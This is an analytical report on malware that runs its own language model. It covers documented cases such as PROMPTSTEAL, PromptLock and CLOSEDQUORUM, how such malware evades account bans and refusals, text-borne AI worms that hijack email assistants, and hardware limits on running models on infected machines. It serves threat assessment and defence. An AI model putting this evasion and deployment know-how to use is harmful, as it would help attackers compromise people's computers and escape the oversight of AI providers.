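# Hardware and model-size limits on autonomous malware that carries its own language model

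## What is malware that carries its own language model?

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. A language model is a program that produces text, one word or piece of a word at a time, and that text can be computer commands as well as English. Malware that carries its own language model brings the model's files onto an infected machine, runs the model there and acts on the output, so it doesn't need an account with an AI company or a connection to one.

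Malware with a built-in language model uses it during the attack, on the victim's hardware, where no AI company can see how the model is being used. In the more familiar misuse of AI, a criminal uses a chatbot only beforehand, for help with a phishing email or a piece of code, and then attacks by ordinary means.

### Worms with fixed instructions

Much of the concern is about worms, which are malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organisation GovAI, uses a slightly wider definition that includes the email worms of around 2000, many of which spread only when someone opened an attachment. Its other terms are standard. A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens the security of software or hardware. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch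 is an update that fixes it. The payload is the part of the malware that carries out the attacker's final aim, such as encrypting files for ransom. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network, whether by a worm or a human attacker.

The two best-known modern worms both date from 2017. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, encrypted files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's National Audit Office on the damage to the National Health Service (NHS). It affected at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts in England and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea, which denies it, and estimate with low confidence that the worm caused roughly $1 billion to $4 billion in damage worldwide.

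NotPetya followed in June. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred, but it spread to companies elsewhere and did about $10 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti put the number of infected machines at around 670,000. That count comes from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security vendor, so it is less reliable than the damage figure, which is estimated from the reported losses of eight firms and the effects on their supply chains.

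Everything either worm could do was in its code on the day of release. Both used an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. Microsoft had already published a patch in March. NHS officials told the National Audit Office that every infected organisation had the same vulnerability, and that patching their systems or properly managing their internet-facing firewalls would have kept WannaCry out. The worm also contained a kill switch, apparently by accident, which a researcher activated about seven hours into the attack.

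### Instructions written on the spot

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the older method "encoded logic" and the newer one "generated logic". With generated logic, the malware gathers information about a machine, a language model proposes a next step, and the result goes back to the model, which can revise the plan if the step failed. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm of this kind and let it spread through an isolated test network.

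Malware that alters itself is older than language models. Halstead and Righetti cite Conficker, a 2008 worm that changed its code after release. A language model adds the ability to choose what to try next based on the result of the last attempt.

This weakens patching as a defence, though by less than it may seem. Generated instructions still need a weakness to work on, and a machine that has none is as safe from a model as it was from WannaCry. But a fixed worm needs one weakness that a great many machines share, plus an exploit that works on all of them without any user's help. Halstead and Righetti regard such exploits as the main bottleneck for worms on the scale of WannaCry, and believe that few actors outside the leading states can develop them. A worm that writes its own instructions could in principle get by with humbler flaws, a different one on each machine. Patching any single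 flaw would then close one route and leave the others open. (Halstead and Righetti confine their study to worms that cannot change their own code after release, so their damage forecasts do not carry over to this case.)

### What a language model consists of

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The file has to be present wherever the model runs. A model's parameter count is how many weights it has, so a 9B model has nine billion. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it is much faster on a graphics processor (GPU) than on a computer's main processor. The input text is called the prompt.

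AI companies keep the weights (trained parameters) of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts and receive answers. Each customer has a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Small models have about 30 billion parameters or fewer, though the cutoff varies between writers. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, use "ultra-small" only for models with under 2 billion.

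Quantization reduces a model's size by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat worse. A 9B model takes up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

A language model by itself only produces text. The agent harness is the software that lets it act on a computer and feeds the results back to it. Researchers usually test the two together on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising intrusion or defence, so the score reflects both. Guan and colleagues suspect that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information that a harness can supply, and only secondarily because they reasoned poorly.

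### Where the model runs, and who can stop it

AI companies limit misuse largely by closing accounts and training their models to refuse harmful requests. Whether either measure affects malware depends on where its model runs.

| Where the model runs | Can a provider ban the account? | Can anyone tighten the refusals? | Is there a server to take down? | Does security on the infected device help? |
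|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an AI company's servers | Yes | Yes | The company already controls it | Yes |
| On another machine that the malware contacts | Only if the attacker rents the machine or the service | Not if the attacker runs the model | Yes | Yes |
| On the infected machine, from weights the malware brought | No | No | No | Yes |

Malware that queries a company's model is the easiest to cut off. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that sent requests to Google's Gemini model while it ran. Google disabled the accounts and infrastructure involved, then used what it had learned to strengthen the model's refusals and the filters around it. Such malware also has to contain an API key and prompts, and defenders can search for both. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports a year-long search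 of VirusTotal, a large collection of suspicious files, that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* notes that most of them were accidental leaks in harmless software, but some led to real malware. When a provider revokes a key, anything that depends on it stops working.

Attackers can reduce this dependence. CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware described in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), consults models from four companies before acting, so a ban by one company won't necessarily stop it.

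Malware that uses an open-weight model can still be cut off from it if the model runs on another company's servers. PROMPTSTEAL, another program that the Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, used an open-weight model that ran on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models for others. Hugging Face could therefore cut off PROMPTSTEAL's access, much as Google could cut off PROMPTFLUX's.

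PromptLock, a proof-of-concept piece of ransomware, is an example of the middle row of the table. It uses an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. SecurityWeek reported that the model would have to run on the victim's own system, but typical computers lack the resources to run it. ESET, the security company that found PromptLock, gave a different account in iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*. It said PromptLock doesn't try to download the model, which is several gigabytes in size, and that an attacker can connect the malware to a model on a server elsewhere. If so, no AI company can close the attacker's account or change what the model refuses to do, because the attacker has a private copy. But the server still has an address and an owner, and the malware stops working when it loses the connection.

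Malware that carries its model's weights can run the model without a server. The model's maker may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but cannot update that training in copies already on other people's disks, and versions without the refusals circulate. Defense then depends on the security of the devices themselves and the networks between them. Most of those devices are commodity endpoints, meaning ordinary office or home equipment such as laptops, phones and television boxes. On machines that run security software, defenders have endpoint telemetry (records of processes, files, resource use and connections). A model that runs on the device must use its memory and processor time, so the attacker escapes the AI company's view but puts a heavier load on the victim's machine.

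### Worms made of text

The phrase "AI worm" can also mean a message that an AI assistant reads, treats as an instruction and passes on to other assistants. Morris II, which spread among email assistants in a laboratory, was an early example. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a later one against OpenClaw, an open-source system for running such assistants. These worms carry no model weights, because the victim has already installed an assistant and connected it to a model, so hardware and model size hardly constrain them. Defending against them means limiting what an assistant may do with text from strangers.

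### Two limits that pull against each other

Malware that carries its own language model needs one capable enough to plan, which means choosing a sensible next step from incomplete findings and recovering when a step fails. The model must also be small enough to copy onto the machines the malware reaches and to run there at a useful speed.

The conflict arises because a model's parameters store what it has learned but also take up disk space and memory. Among models of the same generation, larger ones are usually more capable, though training methods also matter, and a good recent model can beat an older one several times its size. According to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, the 20B version of OpenAI's two open-weight models takes up about 13 gigabytes of disk space and needs a consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The 120B version is substantially better at advanced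 reasoning and coding, but needs an 80-gigabyte GPU of the kind found in data centres. WannaCry's program file was 3.64 megabytes, so a worm carrying even the smaller model would have to move about 3,500 times as much data to each new victim.

Sources disagree about what counts as small enough. Splunk lists the 20B model as suitable for consumer hardware, while Hortea and colleagues class both versions as needing a server. Office laptops usually lack a suitable graphics card, though a gaming computer may well have one. Hortea and colleagues then tested seven far smaller models, from 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and judged even these too demanding for widespread use in present-day malware. A laptop can run models of this size, so they were applying a stricter standard than whether the model runs.

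A smaller model needs less hardware, but its reasoning can be too weak for the task. In *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), a small model on commodity hardware completed 10.9% of the intrusion tasks it attempted against a single target. The software around the model worked, but the model failed systematically wherever it had to recover from an error. The paper concludes that a success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous when attempts cost almost nothing and there are thousands of machines to try.

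That argument is stronger for separate break-ins than for a worm. A worm keeps spreading only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new copy, and producing a copy may require completing several tasks in a row. If three tasks each succeeded 10.9% of the time, independently, all three would succeed about once in 770 attempts. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because real tasks vary in difficulty and aren't independent, but it shows why planning over several steps matters much more to a worm than success at any single step.

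A worm can ease the size limit by running its model on just some of the machines it infects. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran its model only on infected machines with a suitable GPU, and its copies on weaker devices sent queries to those machines. A copy on a television box or a cheap sensor can therefore use a model too large for that device to run, but it loses access to the model if defenders cut its connection to the stronger machine.

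## Has such malware been used in real attacks?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attack in which the malware carried its own model weights. Attackers have used malware that relies on a language model, but in the known cases the model ran on a provider's servers or the malware used AI tools that the victim had already installed.

### Models on a provider's servers

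The best evidence is the Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report on five malicious programs with AI features. Google marked each program as either experimental or "observed in operations", meaning attackers had used it against real targets.

| Program | What it is for | Model it uses while running | Google's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Remote control of a computer | None | Observed in operations |
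| PROMPTFLUX | Installing other malware | Gemini, on Google's servers | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Ransomware | An open-weight OpenAI model | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Stealing documents | A 32B open-weight model, on Hugging Face's servers | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Stealing login tokens | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Observed in operations |

FRUITSHELL is on the list because it contains text meant to mislead the AI systems that defenders use to analyse malware. It doesn't query a model itself, so PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are the only listed malware that queried one in real attacks.

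In June 2025 Google identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. It queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran those commands and sent the results to the attackers.

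The model's contribution was modest, because collecting system details and copying documents are routine jobs for data-stealing malware and a programmer could have written the commands in advance. PROMPTSTEAL ran the model's commands without checking them. In Google's account, the model never received the results or revised a plan, unlike the model in Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm, which did both. The case shows that a state-backed group was willing to rely on a language model during a live operation, but it is weak evidence that a model can plan such an operation.

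PROMPTSTEAL's model would also have been awkward to carry, because its 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, as much as the entire memory of many laptops. APT28 avoided the problem by running the model on Hugging Face's servers, probably with stolen access tokens. Revoking a stolen token would block its use, but banning the attacker's own account wouldn't, because the token belongs to someone else's account.

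QUIETVAULT steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that programmers use to store and share code. It then uses AI command-line tools already on the victim's computer to search for more secrets, so the attacker doesn't have to supply model weights or pay for an account. But the search works only on victims who have such tools, mostly programmers, and the tools usually still depend on a company's model.

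PROMPTFLUX was much less finished. Its developer had disabled the function that was supposed to rewrite its code and had limited the number of requests it could send to Gemini. Google judged that in this state it could not compromise a device or a network. PROMPTFLUX did try to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, but malware spread that way long before language models existed.

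*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Talos, Cisco's security research arm, describes CLOSEDQUORUM as the first reported implant with autonomous command and control. Attackers normally direct malware on a victim's machine through a command and control channel, but CLOSEDQUORUM queries four models before choosing its next action. TechSpot lists them as DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. This is closer to real planning than anything in PROMPTSTEAL, but according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), nobody has confirmed that attackers ever deployed it.

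Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes another program, which uses Anthropic's model to rank a victim's assets by value. The program can switch to a different model if one refuses, or skip the AI step entirely.

Most criminal use of AI has been more ordinary than this. In a February 2026 update on the last quarter of 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI was mainly making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, summarized Google's November findings in *Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop "Intelligent Malware"* (2025). It described malware with language models as not yet widespread and limited by the need to connect to outside AI services.

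### Ransomware 3.0 and PromptLock

PromptLock, the other program that Google labelled experimental, came from a university. On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which used generative AI, and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had found samples for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal. The announcement caused some alarm, but ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and considered it a proof of concept.

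PromptLock turned out to be Ransomware 3.0, a prototype built by researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, who contacted ESET. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of this two days after its announcement. On 3 September, ESET updated its page to say that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples. It kept the phrase "first known case of AI-powered ransomware", which is fair if the phrase includes laboratory work. But PromptLock is not evidence that criminals have used such ransomware, and it shouldn't be counted separately from the NYU prototype.

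*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from start to finish without a human operator. The researchers did ten runs in each of three settings: a personal computer, a company server, and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) standing in for an industrial controller. In each run, they placed ten sensitive files among a few hundred in all.

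In tests, OpenAI's two open-weight models each found about 98% of the files on a machine. The 20B model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the 120B model 69%. Both did worst on the industrial controller, at 38% and 48%. The models then wrote code for the attack itself. Their code for stealing files worked in 65% of runs, and their code for encrypting files worked in 85%.

Refusals hindered the attacks even though no AI company was supervising the models. The 120B model often declined to extract the contents of sensitive files, and on the company server it completed that step in only 10% of runs. The training a developer does before releasing a model can therefore still hinder an attacker, at least until someone removes it.

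These results apply only to what happens after a break-in. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker was already on the machine and that the machine could reach the model over a network. They left out spreading between networks and evading security software, so the experiment provides very little evidence about worms.

The models did not run on the victims' machines either. Raz and colleagues ran them on a separate computer with a 64-core processor, 500 gigabytes of memory and two Nvidia L40 GPUs with 45 gigabytes of memory each. The 120B model's file was about 65 gigabytes, too big for either GPU alone. The 20B model's file was about 14 gigabytes, too big to fit in memory on any of the three victims' machines. The simulated personal computer had 8 gigabytes and the other two had 4 each. Hortea and colleagues therefore class both models as needing a server, although a gaming computer may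 be able to run the 20B model.

Early reports disagreed about where PromptLock's model runs, possibly because ESET's announcement said the malware used it "locally". ESET's fuller explanation, also reported by Infosecurity Magazine, was that the model runs on a remote server, and the NYU experiment supports this.

### Attackers with open models

The clearest sign that attackers use open models outside laboratories comes from the UK government's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, Kris B, Ellen and David Chismon of the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, found that security companies were tracking the same increase.

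The attackers were using what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", agent harnesses designed for legitimate security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the spread of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent framework, which was reportedly used in an October incident that compromised the European Commission.

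The NCSC's statement, as Martin reports it, gives no indication that attackers ran a model on a victim's machine. The NCSC mentioned open models and resold access to companies' models together, and did not say how many attacks used each. It also gave no model sizes, and the most capable open models are far too large for an ordinary computer. Attackers normally run frameworks of this kind on machines they control and reach into the victim's network from there.

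The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The more worrying implication of the statement is that if known weaknesses are enough, an attacker may not need an especially strong model. The NCSC also said that the activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, that future frameworks might be quieter, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

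The agency's annual report, which Martin covered three weeks earlier in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), called it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast doesn't depend on malware running a model on infected machines, since malware that calls a company's model would also fulfill it.

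### Weights that travel with the malware

The only examples of malware that carries its own model are laboratory examples and near misses. Guan and colleagues built a worm that ran its model on infected machines. It drew press coverage, such as *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026), but it never left an isolated test network.

In a superficially similar case from November 2026, criminals used model files to spread malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. In the main campaign, the model files contained a hidden program for controlling Windows computers.

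The attackers in this campaign used a language model as bait, hiding malware in the files people downloaded to get it. The malware this report covers would instead carry a model to generate its instructions. The 2,428 downloads are an upper limit on the number of victims, since someone can download a file without triggering the malware hidden in it. The campaign does show that criminals have noticed how readily people install large model files from strangers.

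### How much the lack of reports proves

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against kinds of attack that would be more likely to become public. If an attack of some kind would have had a 95% chance of becoming public, hearing of none cuts the odds that one happened to a twentieth of what they were. If the chance was 20%, hearing of none cuts the odds by only a fifth. These percentages are illustrative, but real attacks probably differ about that much in how likely they are to become public.

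It is safe to say that no large worm has spread with its own language model, because it would have been noticed quickly. WannaCry was front-page news within a day. Investigators of a comparable worm would have had thousands of infected machines to examine, and many of them would have contained a model file of several gigabytes.

A quiet intrusion into one company could go unreported, because the victim may never notice it, or may discover it and tell nobody. Television boxes and cheap sensors seldom run security software, so an infection there may leave no records to study.

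Researchers are looking for AI malware and have been finding it early. They found PROMPTFLUX, PromptLock and CLOSEDQUORUM, and none had been linked to a confirmed attack when it was found. Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM with CAIRN, an open-source framework for hunting malware that uses AI (Markovic, 2026, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). If prototypes of self-contained malware were common, researchers would probably have found one by now.

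However, some of the search methods are better suited to finding malware that calls a hosted model than malware that carries its own. SentinelOne searched VirusTotal for API keys and prompts, but malware with its own weights would contain only the prompts.

Public reports also lag behind attacks. On 3 November 2026, British officials said they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September. The two statements may not refer to quite the same thing, but they suggest that a trend can run for a couple of months before the public hears of it. A lack of reports of this malware from autumn 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that it wasn't used than a lack of reports from 2025.

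Attackers have had little reason to build malware that carries its own model, so even a complete record with no cases wouldn't show that it is impossible. APT28 used a stolen token to access a 32B model, which avoided having to move 16 gigabytes onto each victim's computer. Other attackers can do this by buying resold access or renting a server. Carrying the weights becomes worthwhile mainly when the infected machine can't reach the internet, or if AI companies and hosting providers get much better at cutting attackers off.

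## What does a language model need from a computer, and which computers can supply it?

A computer needs enough memory to hold a language model and enough memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read data from memory) to run it at a useful speed. These limits apply equally to malware and ordinary software, so the worked example here is a legitimate assistant that someone runs on their own laptop.

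### How much memory a model takes

The memory for a model's weights, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight because a byte has eight bits. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes. At 16 bits, it would need 54 gigabytes.

Real files are usually somewhat larger than the formula's estimate, because developers often keep some weights at higher precision and quantized formats also store scaling factors for each block of weights. The formula gives 10 gigabytes for OpenAI's 20B model and 60 gigabytes for its 120B model, but the files in the Ransomware 3.0 experiment were about 14 and 65 gigabytes.

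A running model also needs working memory. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that it has read or written, it stores numbers called keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them later. Engineers call this store the KV cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its size in bytes, for one text with 16-bit numbers, as:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2

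The first 2 is there because the cache stores both keys and values, and the last 2 is the number of bytes in a 16-bit number. Layers are the successive stages of the model, and heads are the parts of a layer that relate each token to earlier ones. The model's design fixes everything except the number of tokens, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text.

*Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) gives the KV cache size for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, as 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. The model has 32 layers, so the cache takes about 67 megabytes for a text of 512 tokens and 4.3 gigabytes for one of 32,768 tokens. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits reduces them to about 4 gigabytes but doesn't shrink the cache, so with the longer text the cache is bigger than the model. Software has to compress the cache separately.

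Older model designs can need a much larger key-value cache. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7B CodeLlama model, which needs 50 gigabytes for the cache with a text of 100,000 tokens and 14 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits. Llama-3.1-8B would need about 13 gigabytes of cache for the same text, because it has a quarter as many key-value heads. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fit on a machine, at least for long tasks.

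### How fast it can write

A standard model writes one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory for each one. It performs only two arithmetic operations per weight, according to *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on running models on small devices. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data, and the maximum speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token.

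A 27B model at 4 bits takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second it can generate at most 100 ÷ 13.5, or about 7, tokens a second. That is around five English words, which is fast enough for a chat.

A recent laptop typically has a memory bandwidth of around 100 gigabytes per second. An older one may have 50, and the GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, has about 450. The table gives the maximum speeds for short texts, with all models at 4 bits.

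| Model | Memory for weights | Read per token | Tokens per second at 50 GB/s | At 100 GB/s | At 450 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1 GB | 1 GB | 50 | 100 | 450 |
| 4B | 2 GB | 2 GB | 25 | 50 | 225 |
| 9B | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 11 | 22 | 100 |
| 27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 4 | 7 | 33 |
| 30B, using 3B per token | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 33 | 67 | 300 |

Real programs fall well short of these ceilings. The software in *LazyWeights* used 40% to 64% of the available bandwidth on Nvidia's Orin Nano Super, a small computer board. At that efficiency, the 27B model on the 100 GB/s laptop would generate 3 to 5 tokens a second.

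The model also writes more slowly as the text gets longer, because for every token it has to read the growing cache as well as the weights. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B with 16-bit weights, the cache accounts for 0.5% of all reads at 512 tokens and 24.2% at 32,768, according to *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding*. With 4-bit weights, the cache is a larger share of a smaller total, so long texts slow the model by a larger proportion. At a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second, a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B could write up to 25 tokens a second at the start of a task but only about 12 once the text reached 32,768 tokens.

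A computer can run a model that doesn't fit in memory by reading the missing part from disk for every token, but this is very slow. If the laptop has 16 gigabytes of memory, of which 11 are free, it has to read 2.5 gigabytes of the 27B model from disk for each token. This takes about 0.8 seconds on a drive that reads 3 gigabytes per second. The model's speed falls from 7 tokens a second to about one, even though more than four fifths of the model is in memory. Memory size is therefore close to a hard limit, while low memory bandwidth only makes a model slower.

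### Models that use only part of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token. It divides most of them into groups called experts, and a small component picks a few experts for each token. The 30B model in the table uses 3 billion parameters per token, so it reads 1.5 gigabytes instead of 15 and can write about nine times as fast as the 27B model. OpenAI's 20B model, also of this type, uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token.

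The computer still needs memory for all the experts. The choice of experts changes from token to token and the software can't know it far in advance, so any expert left on disk may be needed next. Malware that carried such a model would also have to transfer the whole file to each machine that would run it.

Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit computers with plenty of slow memory, such as a laptop with 32 gigabytes and no graphics card. They don't help when a computer has too little memory. They are faster than a standard model with the same total number of parameters, but they tend to be less capable.

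### Why agents suffer most from low speed

A model can read many tokens at once, using each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* therefore describes reading as limited by arithmetic and writing as limited by memory bandwidth. At two operations per weight, a 27B model needs 54 billion operations to read one token. A laptop processor that sustained a trillion operations a second would read about 19 tokens a second, and a graphics card that sustained 30 trillion would read about 560.

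This hardly matters in a chat. If someone asks the laptop assistant a 50-token question and gets a 300-token answer, the exchange takes about 43 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the answer.

An agent has much more text to process, because it reads files, logs and error messages, writes out its reasoning and a command, then reads the result and starts again. Suppose a programmer asks the assistant to fix a bug, and the job takes 40 steps, each with 1,000 new tokens to read and 500 to write. Even at its theoretical maximum speed, the laptop would take 36 minutes to read and 45 to write, or about 80 minutes in total. The graphics card would take about 11 minutes. The text would also reach 60,000 tokens, which would fill nearly 8 gigabytes of cache even in Llama-3.1-8B.

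These numbers are illustrative, but texts are getting longer. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), models that reason at length before answering are pushing the text per request from about a thousand tokens towards 100,000 to a million. Agents usually rely on such reasoning, and they also have to read the output of every command they run.

Malware can tolerate delays better than a programmer can, because nobody is waiting for an answer. An attacker who wants one company's documents may not care whether the search takes ten minutes or all night. But speed matters a great deal for a worm. If each new infection took a model as long as the 80-minute bug fix, a worm would complete only about five rounds of copying in the seven hours that WannaCry had. A slow model also occupies the victim's memory and processor for longer.

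### Gaming PCs

The best public data on installed hardware covers gaming PCs. Valve, which runs the Steam games store, publishes a monthly survey of its users' machines. TechRadar reported that in the July 2026 survey, 36% of users had a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and 47% had one with 8 gigabytes or less. About a third of gaming PCs therefore seem able to hold the 27B model entirely in graphics memory, with a couple of gigabytes left for the cache.

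The true share is probably a good deal lower. In the survey, the proportion of users with exactly 16 gigabytes rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9% less than a year later, which is hard to reconcile with the cards people own. HotHardware pointed out that the RTX 5060 Ti, the most common card available with 16 gigabytes, accounted for only 2.4% of users, and some of those had the 8-gigabyte version. It suspects that the survey is counting integrated graphics, which use the computer's main memory, or misreporting main memory as graphics memory.

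The mistake matters more for speed than for capacity. Borrowed memory can also hold a model, but it transfers data at perhaps 100 gigabytes per second instead of 450, so the 27B model would generate at most 7 tokens a second instead of 33.

The November results are inconclusive. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, noted "extreme swings" in graphics memory that looked more like a sampling error or a change in how Valve detects it than a real change in hardware. The July figures are probably safer to use, with HotHardware's objection in mind.

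Main memory seems to be shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* reported that the share of surveyed machines with 32 gigabytes fell by more than 5% in October 2026, while the shares with 8 and 16 gigabytes rose. A single month is weak evidence, and Digital Foundry noted that October's results reversed many of September's changes.

Data from CPU-Z, a free program that identifies a PC's components, cover a longer period and show the same trend. Liu (2026) found in *PC's with 64GB of RAM plummet 18% as memory prices soar* that the share of PCs with 64 gigabytes of memory fell 18% in a year, and that memory capacity was dropping for the first time. People who install CPU-Z tend to be enthusiasts, so ordinary PCs probably had less memory than theirs to begin with.

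### Office PCs

There doesn't seem to be a comparable public survey of office computers, although they matter more to most companies' security. The nearest evidence is a discussion among IT managers that HP wrote up for its corporate customers. A manager at a large software company said 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory was still fine for standard users, but employees working with AI often needed 128 because they wanted to run large models locally. This is one person's account, published by a company that sells PCs, and a software company probably buys better machines than most employers.

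If 16 gigabytes of memory is typical, and Windows and a few open programs use about half, about 8 gigabytes are left for a model. A 9B model at 4 bits would fit, with room for a moderate cache. A 27B model would not fit in that space, but it would fit on a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Without a graphics card, it would generate 4 to 7 tokens a second at best.

Averages can mislead here, because a few well-equipped machines can run the model for all the others, as they did for the University of Toronto worm. Software engineers' computers with 128 gigabytes of memory make up a small share of a company's machines, but even one of them can hold a much larger model than a typical machine can.

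### Phones and household devices

Public figures on phones cover price better than memory. The market research firm IDC counted 1.27 billion phones shipped in 2025, of which 533 million (42%) were priced below $200, as reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). These phones usually have 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, and the operating system takes a large part of it.

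More powerful phones can run small models, and some come with one installed. Apple announced an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters in 2024, and the first iPhones to support it had 8 gigabytes of memory. But phones are poorly suited to malware that runs its own model. Their operating systems isolate apps from each other and readily shut down background apps that use a lot of memory. Sustained computation also heats the phone and drains the battery.

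Household devices have even less memory. Television boxes commonly have 1 to 4 gigabytes, and many routers and cameras have less than one. A 2-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes a gigabyte before counting any cache, so only the devices with more memory could hold one. Researchers have tested a small model on television boxes.

Processor speed can also be the bottleneck on very cheap hardware. On a weaker board than the Orin Nano Super, *LazyWeights* found that arithmetic limited speed, so reducing the bytes per token saved little time. A 7B model didn't fit in that board's memory, and reading from storage became the main delay. The speeds in the table are therefore too high for such devices.

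### AI PCs and built-in models

Manufacturers sell "AI PCs", ordinary computers meant to run models locally. These contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for the arithmetic in AI programs. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot+ label for such machines in 2024, it required an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second and at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

An NPU adds arithmetic capacity, so it can help a laptop process a prompt faster. It doesn't raise the limit on how fast the model generates text, because it uses the same main memory as the rest of the laptop. For running a language model, the required 16 gigabytes of memory may help as much as the NPU.

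Demand for AI PCs has been uneven. According to TBR's *Supply Chain Threatens the Rise of AI PC in 2026*, many business buyers in 2025 were unwilling to pay 10% to 20% more for one. In Futurum Group's survey for the first half of 2026, organisations expected to increase spending on AI PCs by an average of 18.8% over the year. But excitement about the AI features had fallen by 10 to 15 points since the previous survey, and when prices are rising, spending can grow faster than the number of machines bought. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reports that the industry is selling fewer PCs and earning more from expensive ones.

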